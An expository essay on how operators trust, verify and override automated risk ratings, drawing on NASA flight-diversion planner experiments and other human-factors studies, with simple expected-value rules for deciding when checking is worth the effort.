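# Automated risk ratings: how operators trust and check them, and how display design changes what they do

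## What a risk rating display shows and what the operator can do with it

A risk rating display shows an operator an automated system's estimate of how likely, or how bad, some unwanted outcome is. Doctors see such ratings for patients, child-welfare caseworkers for families, airport screeners for bags, and security staff for actions that software is about to take. Many of these systems also recommend what to do. The operator still makes the decision but usually has others waiting, and so has to choose in each case how much of the system's work to accept without checking it.

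### The parts of the screen

An airline dispatcher plans and follows flights from the ground. If storms close an aircraft's destination airport, the dispatcher must send it somewhere else. A panel on the dispatcher's screen might read "Divert to Cheyenne, 55% chance of completing the approach and landing."

NASA built a tool, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, that estimates the risk of going to each runway within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft and recommends the best one. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had twelve airline pilots use it in a simulator with three versions of its window. The simplest version showed only the *recommended option*, the course of action the system considers best. This was an airport and runway, with the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. The second version added a *risk rating*,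 the system's estimate of how likely or how bad an unwanted outcome is. This tool showed the rating as a percentage, but in other systems it may be a band or a colour. The third version added *reasons*, short statements of what about the route, approach or landing had raised or lowered the percentage. In all versions, the pilots could ask about *alternatives*, meaning any other runway, and could open the airport weather broadcasts and approach charts that the planner used.

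None of the three versions showed *system confidence*, the system's estimate of how likely its own advice is to be right. Many other displays show it, so the imagined panel has a line for it.

Researchers use *transparency* to mean how much a display reveals about what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. A later build of the NASA tool was more transparent. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues showed four dispatchers and two pilots a ranked list of airports, with the factors behind the ranking and the weight on each. For a medical emergency, the tool ranked Cheyenne above Denver, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three miles from the runway. Operators could change the weights and run the query again. One participant said that no dispatcher would be comfortable deciding "without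 knowing why".

### Option risk, system confidence and stakes

The 55% on the panel is the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, and it doesn't show how reliable that estimate is. If the planner draws on thousands of approaches by the same type of aircraft in the same crosswind, and 55% of them ended in a landing at the first attempt, the option is risky but the estimate is almost certain. If the planner has only an hour-old weather report and a handful of past cases, the panel still shows 55%, but the true chance might be 35% or 75%. A dispatcher who opens the weather data may learn a lot in the second case but almost nothing in the first. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) gives the usual names for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no further information removes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, which further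 information can in principle reduce.

Confidence in a figure is also not quite the same as confidence in the advice. If the chance of landing is rated at 55% for Cheyenne and 30% for the next best airport, Cheyenne can be almost certain to be the right recommendation, however poor the odds of landing there. If the next best airport is rated at 53%, an error of a few points in either figure could reverse the ranking, so the recommendation is almost as likely to be wrong as right. The choice also matters much less in that case, at least if the two airports differ only in landing risk.

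Displays blur risk and confidence partly because, in yes-or-no systems, both come from one number. A model that gives a patient a 10% chance of a disease will report "no disease, 90% confident". When a system recommends one of several actions, risk and confidence are separate numbers, and the operator can't tell which one a label such as "confidence: 55%" refers to.

Intelligence agencies faced this problem in written reports long before most designers faced it on screens. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees US intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to state both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. "Likely" means a 55 to 80% chance, while "high confidence" refers to the quality of the evidence and logic. The rules forbid putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A research note from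 the US National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that questions from senior readers had revealed confusion over assessments that did so. But leaving confidence out deprives readers of information they would use. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* reports that viewers spontaneously take a forecaster's stated confidence into account in their decisions.

Neither number measures how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. In the NASA tool, "success" meant landing at the first attempt, so a 55% rating meant a 45% chance of a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the approach and climbs away. The panel would show 55% whether the aircraft had an hour of fuel left, which would make a go-around a nuisance, or ten minutes, which would make it an emergency.

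Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, works this through for a model that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, in readings from wearable sensors. Acting on a healthy patient wastes money on tests. Doing nothing for an ill one risks a stroke. If correct decisions cost nothing extra, the two choices have equal expected cost when the probability of disease is

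p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

and above p* it pays to act. Bench raised the yearly chance of stroke after a missed case from 2.5% to 3.7% and then 5.5%, and the cut-off fell from 0.381 to 0.293 and then 0.218. By the formula, a miss goes from costing about 1.6 times as much as a false alarm to about 3.6 times. A patient whom the model puts at 0.30 should therefore go home under the mildest assumption and go for tests under the other two, with no change in the model's output. Bench calls this a toy model (it counts only money, over one year), and the exact cut-offs shouldn't travel to any real clinic. The dependence on stakes does travel. Somebody has to supply the stakes, whether the designer in setting a threshold or the operator at the screen.

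Operators can also misread the colours. In the version that Brandt and colleagues tested, red, amber and green showed how soon an aircraft needed attention. A dispatcher used to risk scores could easily assume that a red aircraft faced a dangerous landing.

### Accepting, verifying, exploring and overriding

The dispatcher can send the aircraft to Cheyenne at once or check first. Sadler and colleagues divide checking into two kinds. *Verification* is looking at the underlying data to see whether the system's rating or advice is right. In their simulator, this meant opening the weather broadcast or the approach chart for the recommended airport. *Exploration* is looking at options other than the recommended one, for example by asking for the planner's rating of Pueblo. Verification can show that the 55% should have been 40%, but not that Pueblo offers 70%. An operator may believe the risk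 figure but doubt that the system has found the best airport, which is roughly how NASA's pilots seem to have behaved.

With or without checking first, the operator either carries out the recommended option or overrides it and does something else. Carrying it out counts as *agreement* even if the operator didn't check, because a log entry showing that the aircraft went to Cheyenne is the same whether the dispatcher spent four minutes on the charts or none.

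Operators may agree with advice without being influenced by it. The dispatcher might have chosen Cheyenne anyway. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the person made a decision before seeing the advice and the advice then contradicted it. A buyer who knows only that operators follow a product's advice 90% of the time knows very little about whether the product is safe or useful.

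### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for problems in how people use automation comes from two papers in the journal *Human Factors*. In one, published in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation so heavily that the operator stops monitoring it or makes bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real event is, so most alarms are false and operators start to ignore them. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how that affects the operator's job.

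*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. *Reliance* is behaviour, what the operator does with the system's output. The paper gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

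A vendor's trust survey measures operators' attitudes to a system, which may differ from how they use it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed the research and found no reliable link between the two. People have reported high trust in a system and then switched to manual control, and people who reported low trust have still relied on a poor system, particularly under heavy workload. The review also follows some research on alarms in using "reliance" more narrowly to mean accepting silence as a sign that all is well, and "compliance" to mean acting when the alarm sounds. The distinction matters because missed events make operators less willing to trust silence, while false alarms make them less willing to act.

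*Overreliance* is accepting advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. *Calibration* is the match between how far an operator trusts or relies on a system and how often the system is right. (Engineers also apply the word to the system alone, calling a risk model calibrated if about 55% of the landings it rates at 55% succeed.) Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely an operator's trust follows differences in what the automation can do. Calibration is less useful without resolution, because a dispatcher who puts 75% trust in every recommendation from a planner that is right 75% of the time is calibrated on average but can't tell which quarter of the recommendations to refuse.

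*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for or weighing other information. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act names the bias and obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it, though awareness may not change anyone's behaviour.

### The four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which leaves four possibilities.

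| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance: the aircraft goes to the best available airport | Underreliance: the dispatcher passes over the best airport for a worse one |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: the aircraft goes to Cheyenne although a better airport was open | Correct rejection: the dispatcher finds the better airport |

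Advice is "right" if it recommends the best option available at the time, whatever the outcome. If the best available airport offers a 55% chance of landing on the first attempt, an aircraft sent there will often need a second, but the advice was still right. Experimenters usually choose tasks with a known answer so they can tell whether the advice was right. In operations, somebody has to work out afterwards which option was best, and that can be hard.

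Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating the operator's job as one of signal detection, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory separates two things that a single accuracy score combines. *Sensitivity* is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. *Bias towards agreeing* is how readily the operator accepts advice whatever its quality. An operator who accepts 90% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice has a strong bias towards agreeing and no sensitivity, while one who accepts 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has high sensitivity. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a similar definition of appropriate reliance, which is telling right advice from wrong and then acting on the difference.

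A display can make people agree with a system more often while leaving them hardly any better at knowing when to agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group accepted right advice more often than the first (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The rejection rates are based only on the quarter of cases where the system was wrong, and a test across all four displays in the experiment could not distinguish the differences in those rates from chance. A pooled comparison did find a drop in rejections, from 41.9%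 for displays without the separate verdicts to 35.8% for displays with them.

Overall accuracy nevertheless rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the system was right more often than the people were. Someone who accepted all of its advice would have scored 75%. Per thousand cases, people using the richer display accepted right advice about 72 more times and wrong advice about 20 more times. That looks worthwhile for used cars, but not where accepting wrong advice does more than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as may well be true for a diverted aircraft or a missed infection.

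People can also be biased against automated advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When the advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong a little, but mostly they kept their original answer. These acceptance rates are far lower than in the used-car experiment, partly because Berger and colleagues looked only at disagreements, whereas Mishra and colleagues also counted people who would have given the same answer unaided.

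Pushing operators to agree more, or to doubt more, helps in some settings and does harm in others, depending on how good the system is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Better sensitivity helps in every setting, but a dispatcher gets it mostly by checking, which takes time. A dispatcher with six aircraft to divert may have time to open the weather data for only two. The most useful two to check are those where the system's figure is unreliable and a wrong choice would have serious consequences, and these may not be the two with the worst risk ratings. Can a display direct the dispatcher to them?

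## How pilots responded to displayed landing risk in NASA's experiments

NASA's simulator studies of its diversion planner suggest that a display can change what pilots check, though not always in the most useful way. When the planner's window showed the chance of landing, pilots looked at other airports about twice as often for aircraft with poor odds as for aircraft with good ones. But they opened the weather reports and charts the figure was based on less often than when no figure was shown, even when the odds were poor. Sadler and colleagues concluded that the pilots believed the planner's risk estimates but not that it had found the best airport, though this explanation is much less clear than the behaviour itself.

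### Six aircraft and three windows

NASA was exploring whether an airliner could fly with one pilot on board instead of two. Someone on the ground, part dispatcher and part first officer, would help when a flight ran into trouble, and the planner would help that person choose an airport quickly. The job doesn't exist yet, so Sadler and colleagues asked twelve airline pilots, eight captains and four first officers, to play the role. All had diverted real flights, and all but one had flown more than 10,000 hours.

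Each pilot worked through six scenarios set over Colorado and the surrounding states. In each scenario, the pilot chose where six aircraft should land, taking them in a fixed order, under time pressure and without consulting anyone. A real ground operator would talk to the crew and air traffic control first. Each pilot used each of the planner's three windows, from the bare recommendation to the one with a rating and reasons, for two scenarios in a row. The order of the windows varied between pilots, and each scenario appeared equally often with each window, so neither practice nor an unusually hard scenario should have favoured one of them.

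Three aircraft in each scenario were low-risk, with an 80 to 100% chance of landing at the first attempt on their best runway. The other three were high-risk, with a best chance of 40 to 65%. The planner always recommended the runway with the best odds by its own calculation, so a pilot looking for a safer runway for a high-risk aircraft would never find one by the planner's figures.

The simulator logged the pilots' requests and decisions, with the time of each. From this log, Sadler and colleagues derived three yes-or-no measures for each aircraft: whether the pilot had verified, explored and agreed. Requesting another airport's weather or the planner's evaluation of that airport counted as exploration. These measures are coarse, because opening the recommended airport's weather report counted as verification however briefly the pilot read it, while carefully studying the storms on the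 map counted as neither verification nor exploration.

### What the pilots checked

Each pilot handled six low-risk and six high-risk aircraft with each window, so each percentage that Sadler and colleagues report for a given window and risk level is based on 72 decisions.

| What the pilots saw | Verified | Explored |
|---|---|---|
| No risk rating | 61–65% | 73–74% |
| A rating showing low risk | 28–34% | 37–38% |
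| A rating showing high risk | 41–44% | 76–78% |

The ranges in the first row run between the two risk levels, and those in the other two rows run between the window with reasons and the window without.

Without a rating, the pilots treated low-risk and high-risk aircraft almost exactly alike. This is natural for verification, since a pilot can't know that the weather is bad before opening the report. It is more surprising that they didn't explore alternatives more when the odds were poor, because they had access to all the information the planner used and opened some of it for most aircraft. Either they didn't recognize the dangerous diversions on their own or they didn't act on what they saw.

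When the display showed a risk rating, pilots explored half as much for low-risk aircraft as they did without one, and the same amount for high-risk aircraft. A bad rating therefore didn't make them search harder, as a designer might expect. The reduction was still useful for pilots with six aircraft to land, because they could spend the time on the aircraft that needed it.

Verification fell for both kinds of aircraft. For high-risk aircraft it fell from 65% to 41–44%, a drop of about a third, even though a wrong figure could do the most harm on these flights. Pilots lose little by not checking the weather themselves if the planner has assessed it correctly, but checking is their most direct way of finding out when it hasn't. The effort of checking probably also contributed to the drop. In interviews afterwards, pilots most often asked for fewer menus to reach the information they needed,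 and many wanted the weather and charts to appear automatically.

Adding reasons to the risk figure barely changed either kind of checking. Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no role in the pilots' decisions to verify or explore. This finding is limited to those decisions, and explanations can affect other things (a later section covers the general evidence).

Pilots usually agreed with the recommendation in every condition, sending 79 to 95% of low-risk aircraft and 73 to 86% of high-risk aircraft to the recommended runway. Without a rating, the rate was again the same for both kinds of aircraft, at about 79%. The number of pilots who agreed every time is more revealing. Without a rating, it was five of the twelve for each kind of aircraft. With a figure, it was eight for low-risk aircraft and six for high-risk ones. With a figure and reasons, it was seven for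 low-risk aircraft and two for high-risk ones. Pilots were therefore most willing to refuse a risky recommendation when they could read why it was risky. Perhaps a stated reason, such as a strong crosswind, gave them something specific to object to. However, nobody tested that difference, and with only twelve pilots it could be due to chance.

### Which differences passed a test

Many pilots scored six out of six, so Sadler and colleagues could not compare averages in the usual way and instead used tests based on the rank order of each pilot's scores. Some of the differences in their summary were not statistically significant.

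How often pilots verified depended on which window they used. If the windows made no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 15 times in a thousand (p = 0.015). Across all three windows, pilots verified for 49% of high-risk aircraft and 43% of low-risk ones, a gap the test could not distinguish from chance. Separate tests on the two windows with ratings also found no significant effect of risk. The abstract nevertheless lists more verification at high risk among the key results. Concluding that risk has no effect would be just as unsafe, because twelve pilots are too few to rule out a real difference of about ten percentage points.

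The effect of risk on exploration is the best-supported result in the experiment (p = 0.006). Window transparency had no overall effect on exploration. When low-risk aircraft were analyzed alone, it did have an effect (p = 0.018), but it had none for high-risk aircraft, which is consistent with the table. The abstract's general statement that pilots explored more with less transparent windows therefore holds only for low-risk aircraft.

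Risk had a barely significant effect on agreement (p = 0.046), and the window had no significant effect. One sentence in the results says pilots were *more* likely to choose the recommended runway as risk increased, but this must be a slip, because the percentages and Sadler and colleagues' own discussion show the reverse. They also credit transparency with raising agreement, in both the abstract and the conclusion, although their own test found no such effect.

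The argument about trust depends on displayed risk having affected pilots' exploration but not their verification. Sadler and colleagues did not test that contrast directly. They found that the difference in exploration was statistically significant and the difference in verification was not, which is weaker evidence than a test showing that the two differ. The contrast is still believable, because exploration changed by about 40 points and verification by about ten.

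### Did the pilots doubt the ranking?

Sadler and colleagues hypothesize that pilots accepted the planner's risk ratings but didn't accept that it had already found the best airport. Pilots who saw a poor rating mostly didn't check it against the weather report, but they did look for another airport. The researchers formed this hypothesis after seeing the data, and they admit they don't know why pilots would trust the planner to rate airports but not to choose one. One interview gives the hypothesis some support. A pilot suggested a method for choosing airports that was in effect the one the planner already used, so that pilot, at least, hadn't understood how the planner reached its recommendation.

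No trust questionnaire stands behind the idea. The pilots rated their trust once for each window, after twelve aircraft of which half were low-risk and half high-risk, so the ratings can't show whether trust fell when the odds were poor. Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, report the trust results in more detail. The questionnaire had seven statements about the planner as a whole, such as "I think using the [ACFP] will lead to positive outcomes". Its published examples don't separate belief in the risk figures from belief in the ranking. Trust was highest with reasons and lowest with the bare recommendation. It also depended on the order in which pilots met the windows. The bare recommendation earned less trust from pilots who had already used a richer window, so some of its low score may reflect what they had just lost. The difference between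 windows remained after Lyons and colleagues adjusted for order. (They count 13 pilots where Sadler and colleagues count 12.)

The claim that pilots distrusted the ranking therefore rests entirely on their exploring, which is a poor measure of distrust. The planner calculates a risk for each runway and recommends the runway with the lowest. To doubt that this runway offered the best odds, a pilot would have to suspect that some of the other runways' figures were wrong, that the planner had overlooked a runway, or that runways shouldn't be ranked by landing odds. The log doesn't show which of these a pilot suspected, and a pilot might explore without doubting the planner at all.

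Pilots may have explored more for high-risk aircraft partly because a low rating leaves more room for improvement. If the planner rates its best runway at 95%, no other runway can improve on it by more than five points, and a busy pilot may accept it without believing or caring that it is the best. At 50%, another runway could be much better, so even a pilot who trusts the planner a lot might spend a few seconds looking. The same slight doubt about the ranking would then lead pilots to explore little for low-risk aircraft and a great deal for high-risk ones. Time pressure would widen this difference because, as Sadler and colleagues point out, the pilots knew that high-risk aircraft would need their attention and had good reason to save effort on the others.

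The window also showed only one runway, so pilots had to ask to see the second-best option. They had a practical reason to ask when the odds were poor, because an aircraft with a 45% chance of having to break off its approach may need somewhere else to land. A pilot who requested the rating for Pueblo may have been planning for a failed approach at Cheyenne, but the request would still count as exploration in the log.

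Professional duty could have the same effect. Captains are responsible for where they land, so a captain about to accept roughly even odds of a go-around may feel obliged to look for something better first, whatever they think of the software. A general duty to be careful should raise verification as well as exploration. Verification was somewhat higher for high-risk aircraft, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this explanation fits the data about as well as the paper's own.

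Pilots may also have doubted a recommendation because their criteria for the best airport differed from the planner's. Asked what matters in a real emergency, they put distance near the top, along with whether the airport had services and facilities for their airline. The planner accounted for distance but not services. A pilot could agree that Cheyenne offered the best odds of a safe landing and still prefer an airport with the airline's own mechanics. More accurate risk estimates would not remove that doubt about the recommendation.

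Pilots seem to have explored alternatives more to check the planner's recommendation than because they disbelieved it. With a rating on the screen, they explored for about 77% of high-risk aircraft and accepted the recommended runway for at least 73%, so for at least half of those aircraft they looked at alternatives and still accepted the planner's choice. Pilots who thought the planner was bad at finding airports might have accepted its choice less often after exploring, although a pilot who suspected an error and found none would also have accepted it.

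The experiment can't show whether less checking made the pilots less safe, because every recommendation was right by the planner's own standard. A pilot who checked nothing and agreed with everything would have made no mistakes by that standard, so the experiment could not detect overreliance. If the planner had used an hour-old weather report for one aircraft, pilots who opened the weather for 28% of low-risk aircraft would seem less likely to notice than pilots who opened it for 61%, but Sadler and colleagues did not test such a case.

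The refusals are just as hard to judge. Depending on the window, pilots sent between 14 and 27% of the high-risk aircraft to runways that had worse odds according to the planner. They may have relied on the planner too little, or they may have used good judgement about factors it didn't account for. Telling which would require an independent assessment of which airport was best, and the published analysis doesn't include one.

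### When the planner lacked information

A simulator experiment with an earlier version of the software, the Emergency Landing Planner, gives a little evidence on both kinds of mistake. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) describe it in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*. The planner's developers gave pilots a ranked list of airports, and in very poor weather the planner generally led to quicker and better decisions. But many pilots preferred long runways to short ones even when the short ones had better weather and wind, and those who passed over a better option for a longer runway tended to crash fatally in the simulator. The pilots could see the ranking but not how risky each option was. Ho and colleagues thought the pilots might have chosen differently if they had known the risk, and set out to test displays that showed it.

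The study used PowerPoint slides instead of a simulator and had no time limit. Twelve commercial pilots each handled six diversions around Denver, one aircraft at a time. For each diversion, they saw five runways in random order, rated the safety of each, and ranked them from best to worst. The three displays were early versions of the later windows. The simplest showed weather and airport information, the second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, and the third added reasons for that estimate.

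In three of the scenarios, the planner took into account all the relevant information the pilots had. In the other three, it left out something the pilots knew, such as a medical emergency on board, a shattered windshield or a loss of cabin pressure. Its top recommendation could then easily be the wrong choice, because it might be far from a hospital or a repair shop.

Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

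| | No rating | Chance of landing | Chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner knew what the pilots knew | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, but the differences within each row were not. Pilots departed from the planner when they had good reason to, as a buyer would hope. The top row is slight evidence against a general distrust of the planner's rankings. When pilots could see the odds for all five runways and had no special knowledge of their own, they ranked the runways in nearly the same order as the planner. However, they were working from the separate figures, because the random order hid the planner's ranking. The study doesn't show how often pilots would choose to explore the options, because the researchers encouraged them to review every one.

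The 0.42 in the bottom row is more worrying because it shows that pilots agreed more with the planner when reasons accompanied the figures, even though the planner had no information about the sick passenger or the broken windshield. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing, leading pilots to agree when they should have disagreed. They also suggest a more mundane explanation, that the three emergencies differed enough to draw uneven responses. The pilots' rankings in those scenarios matched one another less well with reasons (0.48) than with the figure alone (0.65) or with no rating (0.72), which could fit either explanation. Each of these numbers is an average of only about a dozen rankings. Still, the result hints at overreliance in the one study that gave pilots a clear chance to show it, so I would not base a safety case on its absence in other studies.

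Trust rose in this study too, but only the difference between no rating and a rating with reasons was statistically significant. When the display gave reasons, pilots agreed more strongly that they would feel comfortable relying on the planner in future. All twelve preferred that display, and one said that "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". The pilots' confidence in their own choices didn't change between displays and was high throughout, including in the scenarios where the planner lacked information.

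### Ranked lists and adjustable weights

Later versions of the planner showed several airports at once, which rules out one of the rival explanations for exploring. They also revealed a disagreement about the planner's purpose. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, reviews the series of NASA studies. In one study, five dispatchers and five airline pilots used a ground station whose planner flagged the risk factors at each possible airport. They found the planner useful, and one praised being able to check its advice against the weather broadcast instead of trusting it blindly. But they had "significant issues with risk ratings". One participant couldn't tell whether the tool prioritized weather, distance or time, and so reported having "skewed my decisions more toward a personal judgment".

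Of all the remarks in these studies, that comment comes closest to a pilot or dispatcher explaining why a recommendation failed to persuade. The complaint was about the criteria the planner used for ranking, not the accuracy of its figures. Two experts who tried out the scenarios for Sadler and colleagues had made a similar point before the experiment began. They asked to be able to give factors such as crosswind or airport facilities more weight when the situation required it.

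Brandt and colleagues tested a version that let operators do this. Each of the six participants worked for 50 minutes with the full display and 50 minutes with a simpler one, following up to 30 aircraft and making about six diversions each time. Both displays ranked several airports, and the full one also had the table of factors, the adjustable weights and an electronic checklist.

Strybel, Keeler and colleagues report in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* that five of the same six operators changed the weight on distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory. Only two changed any weight when bad weather closed in on an airport, and only one did so for a fire in a wheel well or for a medical emergency. The operators seem to have had clear priorities for a lavatory fire, which differed from the preset weights. Some of the exploring in Sadler's experiment may have happened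 for the same reason. Those pilots had no weights to adjust, so they could only look for an option that better suited their priorities by asking about other airports one by one.

The full display also made the operators slower. They took 101 seconds to make each flight plan change, compared with 64 with the simpler display, and they spent all of the extra time on the planner and the traffic map. Time spent looking at the planner roughly doubled, from 28 to 54 seconds. Time on the remaining displays, which included the flight instruments and airport charts, fell from 16 seconds to 10, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Strybel and colleagues had chosen time on these remaining displays as a possible sign that operators were verifying the recommendation. If they were right, the pattern resembles Sadler's experiment, in which people who got more information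 from the planner checked its sources less often. But the planner's display included the electronic checklist, and reading it would have added to the time there. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but they have no answer.

The questionnaires don't separate trust in the planner's figures from trust in its choice either. On a nine-point scale, operators' confidence that they had chosen suitable diversions rose from 6.3 with the simpler display to 7.8 with the full one, a statistically significant increase. Their confidence that the planner had recommended suitable diversions rose from 5.3 to 6.7, which was not significant. The two increases are nearly the same size, and with only six operators, the difference in significance is very weak evidence that the full display raised their confidence in themselves more than in the planner. When asked whether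 they would rely on the planner's recommendation without hesitation, operators gave answers near the middle of the scale for both displays.

NASA then moved the tools onto a tablet in a cockpit simulator, where twelve airline pilots flew six scenarios ranging from easy to difficult, three with the full set of features and three without it. The pilots clearly preferred the full set, but Battiste and colleagues report no difference in trust, workload or awareness of the situation. A difficult emergency doesn't necessarily mean a poor chance of landing, so the result isn't direct evidence of how pilots respond to displayed risk.

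None of these later studies varied both the landing risk and whether the display listed alternatives, so they can't settle why pilots made extra requests for high-risk aircraft. An experiment could show the odds for the best three airports from the start for half of the aircraft, and only the recommended airport's odds for the rest. After each aircraft, it could ask the pilot how accurate the displayed odds were and how likely it was that a better airport existed. If pilots had been exploring only because the window hid the alternatives, most of their extra requests for high-risk aircraft would disappear once the list was on the screen. If they doubted that the planner had found the best airport, they would keep asking about airports that weren't on the list, and their estimates of the chance that a better one existed would change with the risk, while their accuracy ratings would stay the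 same.

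## Working out how much checking a case deserves

A check is worth making if, on average, the loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. This principle leads to one rule for verification and another for exploration, and the risk rating matters much more in the exploration rule. In experiments, people usually check more when mistakes do more harm and less when checking takes more work, roughly in line with both rules. They are worse at judging how often a system is wrong, which the verification rule depends on.

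### What a verification is worth

Verifying prevents a loss only if the advice is wrong and the underlying data reveal the mistake to the operator. An operator should therefore verify when

chance the advice is wrong × chance a check would catch it × loss if followed > cost of checking

Suppose that diverting an aircraft to the wrong airport does 100 units of harm, that opening the weather data reveals a wrong recommendation 80% of the time, and that the time the dispatcher spends opening it counts as 5 units of harm. If 10% of the planner's recommendations are wrong, checking prevents 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units of harm on average, so the dispatcher should check. If only 4% are wrong, checking prevents 3.2 units and isn't worth the time. The break-even error rate is 6.25%.

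This rule doesn't include the recommended option's risk rating. A poor rating is a reason to verify only if it comes with less reliable data or a more serious loss, as it may in a storm.

The loss in the rule is how much worse the wrong airport is than the one the dispatcher would choose after finding the mistake. If the aircraft has fuel to reach only one airport, checking can't improve the choice, however bad the weather is there.

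The main downside of a check is that it takes time from other cases, which matters more as workload rises. A dispatcher who can't make every worthwhile check should start with those that save the most per minute. For example, a four-minute check that saves 8 units saves 2 units a minute, so a one-minute check that saves 3.2 units should come first.

The simple rule also assumes that checking never makes things worse, but an operator may misread the data and reject good advice. Checking by someone who can't interpret the data well may do more harm than good. Suppose an operator wrongly rejects 10% of the right recommendations they check, and each mistake loses 40 units. If the advice is right 90% of the time, these mistakes reduce the value of a check by 0.90 × 0.10 × 40 = 3.6 units. The check that was worth 8 units is then worth 4.4, less than its cost of 5.

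### What a search for alternatives is worth

Exploring helps only if a better option exists. Assuming that the operator would recognize it, looking is worthwhile when

chance a better option exists × improvement in the chance of success × loss from failure > cost of looking

Suppose a failed landing is a loss of 100 units, and the dispatcher thinks there is a 20% chance of finding another airport where a safe landing is 10 percentage points more likely. Checking other airports is then worth 0.20 × 0.10 × 100 = 2 units. If the planner rates its airport at 95%, no other airport can be more than 5 points better, so checking is worth at most 0.20 × 0.05 × 100 = 1 unit. If the effort of checking equals a loss of 1.5 units, the dispatcher should check in the first case but not the second.

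The dispatcher trusts the planner equally in both cases and sees a 20% chance that it has missed a better option. At these costs, searching is not worthwhile once the recommended option is rated above 92.5%. The NASA pilots explored more for high-risk aircraft, which is consistent with this calculation.

A risk rating is therefore a better guide to whether to explore than to whether to verify. It is still incomplete, because the chance that a better option exists depends on what the system has left out. If a passenger is ill, for example, the chance of faster treatment may justify looking for another option even when the rating is 95%, because the 5-point limit on improvement applies only to the odds of a successful landing.

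### How people respond to stakes

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how stakes affect checking. Participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the money at stake in each decision and charged participants for using a calculator to verify the advice. When more money was at stake, participants verified more often, as the rule predicts, and were more likely to reject wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload.

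Participants with a more transparent display verified less, were no more accurate, and no longer spent extra time on high-stakes decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because it saved time and effort. They are right if the display already showed what the calculator would have, because further checks would then have caught little. But the display might also have made the advice look more reliable than it was, so that people skipped checks they needed. The drop in verification and the unchanged accuracy are consistent with either explanation.

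Later experiments with a similar task give some support to the favourable one, but one result goes against the rule. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled their group's experiments with this task and found that higher transparency improved accuracy overall. In their new experiments, participants could choose for each mission whether to see the more transparent display. They chose it for 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, which makes sense if they thought the aid was more likely to be wrong on difficult missions. But they chose it no more often when more was at stake.

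Under the rule, higher stakes should make information more valuable. Perhaps participants didn't think the extra detail would help them catch mistakes, in which case higher stakes wouldn't have made it worth checking. That belief would have been reasonable, because people in these experiments who had the more transparent display throughout were faster but no more accurate. If participants did expect the detail to help, then the rule failed here. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, though, because calling up a fuller display is different from paying to verify an answer.

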